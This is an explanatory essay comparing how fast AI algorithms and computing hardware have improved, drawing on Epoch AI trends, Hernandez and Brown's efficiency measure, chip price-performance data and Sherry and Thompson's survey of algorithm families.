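# Algorithmic Progress and Hardware Progress in AI: How Fast Each Has Moved and How We Know

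## What it means for algorithms to keep pace with hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to a result. A computer can reach the same result faster or more cheaply because its chips perform more steps for the money, or because someone has found a procedure that needs fewer steps. People usually call gains from better chips hardware progress and gains from better procedures algorithmic progress. These gains multiply, so a machine twice as fast, running a method with half the steps, finishes in a quarter of the time. Algorithms keep pace with hardware if they improve at least as fast, and whether they have done so depends on what one counts as hardware and the problem size at which one compares the methods.

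### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses. In AI it is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. "Compute" can also mean computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, uses it this way in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to describe the capacity that the largest developers use for research, training and inference.

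Training is the calculation that produces an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has billions of parameters. Inference is running the finished model for users. Either training or inference can become cheaper without the other doing so. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

Sorting shows what a better method can do on an unchanged machine. Suppose a shop wants to put a million customer records in alphabetical order. A simple method that compares every record with every other takes on the order of n² steps for n records, here about a trillion. Quicksort, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare described in 1962, splits the list around one chosen record and then splits each part again. It takes on the order of n log n steps on average, here about 20 million. That is some 50,000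 times less work, and chips that double in speed every two years would need about 31 years to deliver the same gain. With a thousand records, however, the advantage shrinks to about a hundredfold. (These counts leave out constant factors, which vary from program to program.)

Nobody can do this arithmetic for a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains that a network finds approximate answers, and that its problems have no clear measure of difficulty like the length of a list. Researchers have tended to report higher benchmark scores instead, often without regard to the resources used, and differences between scores are hard to interpret. A five-point rise in accuracy removes nearly every remaining error if it starts from 94.99%, but fewer than half if it starts from 89%.

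Hernandez and Brown therefore choose a benchmark and a fixed score, then count the FLOP each method needs in training to reach it. The fewer FLOP a method needs, the higher its algorithmic efficiency, so a method that needs a quarter as many is four times as efficient. OpenAI, where the two worked, compared the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

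A newsletter from Epoch AI explains the same quantity with a graph of capability against training compute. An old method appears as a rising line, and a better method shifts the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. A single number describes the shift only if the lines are parallel; otherwise the gain changes with scale, as the sorting example suggests.

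The newsletter also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for what researchers have measured in AI, because much of the gain may come from better training data, such as carefully filtered text or examples written by another model. The broader term "software progress" covers every non-hardware reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed result, including reductions from better data.

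### Three readings of the question

The narrowest reading compares algorithms with hardware price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. On this reading, the question is whether better methods have cut the cost of a result faster than better chips have. People often use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a measure of hardware progress, although it doesn't measure operations per second or price.

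A broader reading compares algorithmic progress with growth in all the compute that developers use. The largest AI training runs have grown partly because chips improved and partly because developers spent more money on them. Someone who says that "hardware" drove recent AI may well mean this total growth. Algorithms can improve faster than chips and still fall far behind the combined effect of better chips and larger budgets.

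Other writers ask whether software is good enough to exploit the machines people already own. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay from the 1980s, Brooks argued that software would never see twofold gains every two years. He considered hardware the anomaly, because its performance for the price had improved by six orders of magnitude in 30 years, which he believed no other technology had matched. But he was writing about the labour of building programs, which can stay slow even while mathematicians find methods that need far fewer operations.

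A separate complaint is that software wastes the gains from faster hardware. Wirth's law, an adage from the 1990s, holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and his co-authors argued that transistors cannot shrink much further and that the best prospects for faster computing now lie in software, algorithms and chip architecture. Leiserson says in *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, an account of the paper from his own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, that fast-improving chips had let programmers put ease of writing ahead of speed. One habit is to reuse a general program for a narrow job, such as using a recogniser of many spoken words to detect only "yes" and "no". If each such adaptation is 80% as efficient as a custom program, code with twenty layers of them runs at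 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2%, of the possible efficiency, which MIT CSAIL rounds to a hundredfold loss. Much existing software also assumes a processor that does one operation at a time, so it leaves the parallel parts of a modern chip idle.

Writers on the future of AI call the same mismatch hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software for them. Chess is a small historical example. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, today's version of the chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, matches the playing strength of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the hardware existed before the software did. Definitions of the term vary. *Computing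 Overhang* applies its version to new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions and advises them to define the term or avoid it.

An overhang is a gap at one date, so it doesn't measure a rate of progress. The rates that matter for comparison with algorithmic progress are growth in chips per dollar and growth in total compute, and a single equation contains both.

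### The effective-compute identity

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of mental work to automating all of it, breaks the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the money spent on compute for the run. Operations per dollar is the number of FLOP each dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency (Davidson calls it "software") is a ratio relative to a reference year, so the product of the three factors is measured in that year's FLOP. If one FLOP with 2025 methods does the work of ten with 2020 methods, algorithmic efficiency in 2025 is 10 relative to 2020.

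Suppose, for illustration, that each year spending triples, operations per dollar rise by 50%, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year. Each factor's share of that growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 13.5, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
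|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3 | 7.6 months | 42% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.5 | 20.5 months | 16% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 7.6 months | 42% |
| Total compute (spending × operations per dollar) | 4.5 | 5.5 months | 58% |
| Effective compute | 13.5 | 3.2 months | 100% |

On these figures, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year, faster than chips at 1.5 but slower than total compute at 4.5. Over five years, that amounts to a factor of 243 for algorithms, about 7.6 for chips, and about 1,845 for total compute. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether algorithms kept pace, because one compares them with chips and the other with total compute.

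Hernandez and Brown made an estimate of this form, which they labelled more speculative than the rest of their paper. Compute in the largest AI training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain from image recognition to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. If chip performance had doubled every two years, it would have risen 8-fold over those six years. On that assumption, algorithms improved more than chips but far less than total compute, which grew mostly because developers had larger budgets and ran more chips in parallel. The estimate's main weakness is that it applies the 25-fold gain, measured on one task, to all of AI. Hernandez and Brown thought that figure was probably too low.

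Dollars buy chip time, and chips sit idle for part of it, so Epoch AI warns that spending on compute differs from operations performed. It adds that research experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A programmer who keeps the chips busier gets more operations per dollar without changing the algorithm or the chip. This may matter little to the trend for large training runs. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, reports that the share of peak chip performance such runs achieve varied by less than a factor of two over six years, but the commenter selected the runs rather than surveying them systematically.

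Davidson's framework also makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to build a given AI system with 2020 methods, so better methods only reduce how much compute is needed. The framework has no separate factor for data. Forecasters still use the same three trends. Epoch AI, for example, combined them to estimate how long a training run can last before the developer would have done better to wait for cheaper chips and better methods.

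### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some researchers report progress as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double, and others report it as a yearly factor. A doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/d. A doubling time of 8 months therefore gives a yearly factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83, and a doubling time of 24 months gives 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor.

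Converting growth rates to yearly factors makes it possible to compare different technologies. OpenAI cites doubling times of 10 months for DNA sequencing (a factor of about 2.3 a year), two years for transistor density (about 1.41) and six years for solar energy (about 1.12). Brooks's six orders of magnitude in 30 years work out to a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of 1.58 a year. All these figures assume steady growth, so extrapolating a factor from a short period over a decade can be badly misleading.

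### What an efficiency number leaves out

To say that a new method is ten times as efficient, one needs an old method that reaches the same result, and often there is none. Hernandez and Brown measure progress from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that did what no earlier system had done, so their figure leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made. To suggest the size of such omissions, they guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play games, until it matched AlphaGo, the later program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If the old method is brute-force search through every possibility, the ratio becomes astronomical and stops meaning much. OpenAI's summary describes such breakthroughs as moving the cost from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities make up the larger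 part of progress, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. One can partly fill the gap by using a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data and compute grow, to extrapolate the old method to a size nobody could afford to train.

The standard count also misses gains in stability, because it covers only the final, successful training run and leaves out the failures before it. Some improvements are useful because they widen the range of settings at which training works at all. For example, Hernandez and Brown could not get one efficient image network to learn without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, though they suspected that more careful initial settings would have solved the problem. The count can also overstate progress, because a developer may search automatically through many network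 designs, find one that takes very little compute to train, and report only the compute used to train it.

Efficiency also doesn't measure how sophisticated a program is, and sophistication has no agreed unit. Program length is a poor measure, because a longer program may be worse and quicksort fits on a single page. Anyone who asks whether software has become as advanced as hardware has to restate the question in terms of resource use, reliability or what programs can do before evidence can settle it.

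The history of AI gives another reason to distinguish sophistication from efficiency. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a leading AI researcher, claims that over 70 years, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that encode human knowledge of the problem by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program, but far more computation becomes available in little more time than a typical project takes. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human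 vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation they receive.

The essay is about which algorithms benefit from hardware, though people sometimes take it to mean that hardware matters and algorithms do not. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and researchers had to invent better forms of both before Go programs could beat champions. If Sutton is right, the last two factors in the identity are not fully independent, because cheaper computation makes some methods more valuable but not others. A method that seems wasteful on current machines can become the efficient choice a decade later.

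## How fast computing hardware has improved

Sutton's argument relies on the falling price of computation, which has several causes. The best known is that engineers have kept shrinking the transistor, the tiny electrical switch from which chips are built. Other causes also matter, especially for AI chips. Since about 2020, most of the growth in the compute of the largest training runs has come from using more chips for longer.

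### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The extra transistors make computing faster only if they can all work without overheating the chip.

For about thirty years, engineers could make chips do more switching without using more power, for a reason that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink to 70% of their old values, it takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Each switch uses 0.7 cubed, or about a third, of the energy. Power per transistor therefore halves, which offsets the doubled number of transistors, and the chip does nearly three times as much switching on the same power.

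Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when they were off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising much, so they put several processors on each chip instead.

Improvement in energy efficiency has slowed too. Koomey's law describes the growth in operations per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues reported in 2010 that operations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. The older rate amounts to an 83-fold gain per decade, and the newer one to about 14-fold. Both rates are averages over many kinds of machine, and individual products can improve faster.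 AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years.

The energy efficiency of AI machines seems to be improving at close to the slower rate. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power demand doubled each year, which implies that operations per joule rose by a factor of only about 1.25 a year. Efficiency also has a physical limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, but at the rate of improvement since 2000, conventional chips would need several more decades to reach it.

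### What a dollar buys

The price of computing has fallen for longer than Moore's law has existed. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI series in which the price fell by a factor of hundreds of billions between 1940 and 2001. A total fall of 100 billion times over those 61 years is a factor of 1.51 a year, and a fall of 500 billion times is about 1.56, so the yearly rate depends little on the exact total. The series stops before the end of Dennard scaling, so it can't show whether prices kept falling as fast afterwards.

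For AI, the price that matters is the price of specialised chips, called accelerators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these specialised chips.

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, with the company's P100 of 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years that gives:

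37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49 a year

This is a doubling about every 1.7 years, nearly the same as in the long series. The agreement is a little surprising because gains in energy efficiency slowed so much in between. The way the two chips do arithmetic explains much of the agreement.

The same analysis also estimates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023. The fitted growth rate is again 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but the fit is rough because growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then grew at roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives a rate closer to 40% a year.

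Both engineering and market conditions affect these numbers. Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include a large profit margin, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that accounting, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in late 2025, though an outside buyer would probably have found a smaller gap. If Nvidia cut its margin, price-performance would rise without any improvement in the chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, used in its work on the longest sensible training run, was that price-performance grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. Together, these estimates suggest that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.5 a year.

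### Narrower numbers and specialised circuits

Chips can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, so the chip can do more operations per second. Neural networks work well with low-precision arithmetic, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

The 37-fold figure partly corrects for this change. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide doesn't count as an improvement. The P100's narrowest floating-point format has 16 bits, and the GB300's has four. For a model that worked equally well with 4-bit numbers, counting raw operations would give a gain four times as large, about 150-fold per dollar, or a factor of 1.74 a year. On a logarithmic scale, narrower numbers would account for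 a little over a quarter of that growth.

The correction is incomplete because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks faster than the width of the numbers. Halving the width can more than double the operations that fit on a chip, and the 37 still includes any gain beyond doubling. Holding the number format fixed gives a cleaner comparison. R&D World quotes an estimate that AI hardware's performance in 16-bit operations has grown by 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. That estimate measures speed per chip, though, and newer chips cost more.

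Specialised circuits also contribute to the fixed-format figure. To multiply two numbers, a general processor fetches an instruction, reads the numbers, multiplies them and stores the result, and most of the energy goes to the steps other than the multiplication. Nvidia's GPUs since 2017 have included tensor cores, which the 2016 P100 lacks. These units multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads the energy used by the other steps across many multiplications.

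These two techniques are the main basis for Huang's law, the claim that the AI performance of GPUs more than doubles every two years, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how the speed at which a single GPU runs AI models had increased a thousandfold in about ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to skipping zeros in the calculation. By his breakdown, smaller transistors supplied only about 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The breakdown comes from the company that sells the chips and doesn't account for price, and only models whose zeros fall in a suitable pattern gain from skipping them. Still, it helps explain how AI chips kept improving after Dennard scaling ended.

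Lower-precision arithmetic also makes it harder to separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress. Training a model with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers without badly degrading it required new methods, but the benefit appears as more operations per second. Since an operation counts as one FLOP regardless of how many bits its numbers use, most comparisons count the whole gain as hardware progress. Both sources of improvement can also run out. For example, designers can't keep halving the width of numbers for long once they reach 4 bits.

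### The compute of the largest training runs

Compute in the largest training runs has grown much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold.

The same dashboard has the cost of training rising by 3.5 times a year. In terms of the effective-compute identity, spending growth of 3.5 multiplied by price-performance growth of 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the 5 that Epoch AI measured directly. The match is only a rough check, because the three trends cover different periods. But if it is about right, better chips per dollar explain around a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, and larger budgets explain the rest. (Who can afford those budgets is a matter for a later section.)

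One can also split the growth physically, into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, using large models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 80% range | Share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for the same models' total compute, because many developers disclose only some of the inputs. Both figures are below the newer figure of 5, so the three factors don't fully explain recent growth. Better use of chips may have added a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models.

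More recent runs have probably relied more heavily on the number of chips. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If chip speed still grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips, together with how fully developers use them, must grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year for training compute to grow by a factor of 5. Published examples are too few to confirm this. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model that trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. The number of chips grew by a factor of only 1.46 a year between those two models, but Google's Gemini Ultra used even more chips than Llama, and Google didn't publish the number.

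Two of these sources of growth face limits. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is about nine months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

The supply of chips is the other limit. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 a year while the total grows by 3.3, the run's share of world capacity rises by half each year, which can't last. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is already growing more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023.

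### Why peak speed misleads

All the chip figures above use peak performance from manufacturers' specification sheets. A chip reaches its peak only if data arrives as fast as its circuits can use it, and data often arrives more slowly than that when a model is serving users.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. An H200, Nvidia's main chip before Blackwell, can do about 400 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Processing the cache for a long document takes far fewer operations per byte than that, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time, and doubling the chip's peak arithmetic speed would make generating tokens almost no faster.

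In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, a report for Epoch AI, Li (2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once from AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and that the model processes about 1,000 new ones. This workload requires the chip to read a lot of data from memory and do relatively little calculation.

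Recent hardware growth looks much faster when measured by the index than by peak compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips, which made up about half of the peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of the estimated agent capacity. According to the index, one GB300 can do the agent work of eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed.

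But the index is itself calculated from specifications, and it ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. That error is large for anyone planning a data centre, but it would change the growth rate of 4.6 only if older and newer chips fell short by different proportions.

There is some evidence that they do. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many a system can support while still responding quickly enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results, in which a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4. That is a 41-fold difference, compared with eightfold in the index. Per megawatt, the difference was about 24-fold.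 Part of the reason may be that an H200 can barely meet the speed targets, which inflates the ratio, and a test with looser targets could give a much smaller one. So the index may well understate the advance from one generation to the next on some tasks, even though it overstates what a GB300 delivers on Kimi K3.

Software changes measured hardware speed too. MLPerf Training is an independent benchmark that measures how long systems take to train AI models. In its latest round, better tuning alone raised performance by about 20% on AMD's chips and by 20% to 85% on Nvidia's, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. An 85% gain is more than chip performance per dollar typically improves in a year.

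If the cost of serving a model falls tenfold and we attribute to software everything that the improvement in peak FLOP per second doesn't explain, we will credit software with gains that came from faster memory and better links between chips. It would also be a mistake to assume that total agent capacity will keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per chip in the index.

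### Yearly factors for later comparisons

The rates below use peak performance. Those for AI chips per dollar include the correction for narrower numbers.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, all computers | 1940–2001 | about 1.5 | 1.7 years |
| AI chips per dollar, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| AI chips per dollar, average purchase | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
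| Operations per joule | 1950s–2000 | 1.56 | 1.57 years |
| Operations per joule | after 2000 | 1.31 | 2.6 years |
| Compute of the largest training runs | since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |

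## Surveys of recorded algorithms since the 1940s

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one kind of program, solvers for linear optimisation. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to find out whether that case was typical. They compared published formulas for the number of steps each algorithm takes, without running any programs.

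### Running time and problem size

These formulas describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Putting n file names in alphabetical order might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 for a thousand names. As n grows, the n² term becomes much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the smaller term and the constant in front and write O(n²). This means that for large n, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n². This formula is called the algorithm's asymptotic complexity. An O(n log n) method takes fewer steps than an O(n²) method on any large enough input, whatever the constants.

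The saving depends on n, as in the earlier sorting example, which the table extends to a billion records. The last column spreads the saving evenly over 40 years, the assumed gap between the two methods.

| n | n² steps | n log n steps | Saving | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10,000 | 100× | 12% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× | 31% |
| 1 billion | 1 quintillion | 30 billion | 33 million× | 54% |

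So a single discovery can look slower or faster than hardware progress, depending on the problem size. A well-known example from scientific computing is the Poisson equation, which can give the electric field around a set of charges. According to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016), better algorithms for solving the three-dimensional equation on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid and rising transistor density each brought 24 doublings over equivalent periods. On finer grids, which are now routine, the algorithms improved more than the hardware.

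### Building the catalogue

Sherry and Thompson looked at the courses of 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subfields that many of them taught, from cryptography to robotics. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They catalogued a problem if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper had addressed it. Algorithms that solve the same problem form a family, and the catalogue has 113 families with about eight algorithms in each.

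An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers its family's worst-case complexity, the most steps an algorithm could need on any input of a given size. Few algorithms do this, and the average family has had 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm.

One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, such as the best stretch in a list of daily gains and losses. The obvious method tries every start and end and adds up everything in between, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, cut this to n², and Michael Shamos then cut it to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that passes through the list once, in about n steps. It keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative.

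To turn such a history into a rate, Sherry and Thompson use

yearly improvement = (steps of first algorithm ÷ steps of latest algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. They count only years since 1940, because otherwise an algorithm known to the ancient Greeks would have a rate close to zero. They also treat a gain as zero if both the old and the new method would take impossibly long. For the largest-sum problem with a million numbers, the ratio is a trillion. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, that comes to 93% a year, although the last improvement came in 1982.

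### How many families outpaced hardware

Sherry and Thompson measure hardware progress by the average growth from 1978 to 2017 in scores on SPECInt, a benchmark for general-purpose processors. The benchmark measures only speed, not price or the number of machines. Sherry and Thompson could calculate comparable rates for 110 algorithm families.

| Problem size | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
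|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, or more than elevenfold. Most of these fast-improving families started with an exponential algorithm, one whose work multiplies with each added item. If each item doubles the work, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish, even with better chips. Almost a third of all families started with an algorithm whose work grew at least exponentially. One of them concerns the best layout for a search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. In 1971 Donald Knuth replaced its exponential method with one that takes n³ steps for n items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced that to n log n.

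Press accounts often repeat the 43% figure without saying that it applies only to problems of size one billion. It also includes the 14% of families with transformative improvement. If that 14% is the same at every size, the families that beat hardware by a smaller margin make up about 29% at a billion, 16% at a million and 4% at a thousand. The paper's own summary may have caused some of the confusion, since it gives "30%–43%" for "moderate-sized problems". *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the whole range to problems of size one million, where the correct figure is 30%.

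The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Thompson says that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware at "billions or trillions of data points", but the median family reaches that point only near the top of his range. Algorithms fare even worse against computing per dollar, because it has grown by about 50% a year for much of the period.

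The algorithm series also counts discoveries from as far back as 1940, while the hardware series starts in 1978. Exact algorithms improved fastest in the 1970s, when 34% of the families then known improved, so starting both series in 1978 would probably make algorithms look worse.

### Records that no program uses

Dropping constants exaggerates the catalogue's gains if the newer algorithms have much larger constants. Sherry and Thompson were able to test this for 65% of the families by reconstructing the full step counts of the first and last algorithms, mostly from the outlines of the procedures in the original papers. The gains with and without constants were nearly identical. The other 35% are more doubtful because, as Sherry and Thompson point out, complicated algorithms may be both harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

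Matrix multiplication is the clearest case, and neural networks spend most of their calculation on it. Multiplying two N × N matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about N³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when each entry is a block of a larger matrix, and applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the total to about N^2.81. Some software libraries use it for large matrices. Later methods have lower exponents, but their constant factors are so large that they would be faster only on matrices too big for any existing computer.

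By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3755. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, but the proof did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed one within the month, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites further work on the result, including a manuscript with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The bound therefore looks sound, but Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are too large for practical use.

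For two matrices with a thousand rows each, the formulas give Strassen's method a 3.8-fold gain over the schoolbook method, the August record a 77-fold gain and the October result a 178-fold gain. (Sherry and Thompson count entries, so they would call this a problem of size one million.) Real programs gain roughly 3.8-fold at best. The October result more than doubled the family's progress as measured by the formulas, but it made no program faster.

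Counting worst-case steps can also hide useful progress. Quicksort takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, so by the catalogue's rule it is no better than comparing every record with every other, even though it is usually far faster.

### What the textbooks leave out

Textbook authors like problems with interesting solutions, which probably favours families that have improved. The starting point also makes algorithmic progress look larger, because a family's first entry is often a brute-force method that nobody would have used on a large problem. On the other hand, Sherry and Thompson left out progress from methods that save memory or spread the same work over many processors, and from all methods that give an approximate answer.

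Finding an approximate answer can be far faster than finding an exact one. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, including Thompson, 2026) surveys 118 problems and describes the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, while a method that guarantees a route no more than 1.5 times the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Only about a fifth of the problems surveyed have benefited substantially from approximation. Neural networks also give approximate answers, so the catalogue of exact algorithms can't supply a rate of progress for modern AI.

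Algorithms have improved less in memory use than in speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), a companion survey, finds that nearly 80% of families have had no asymptotic reduction in memory use since their first algorithm. That matters more now that many chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

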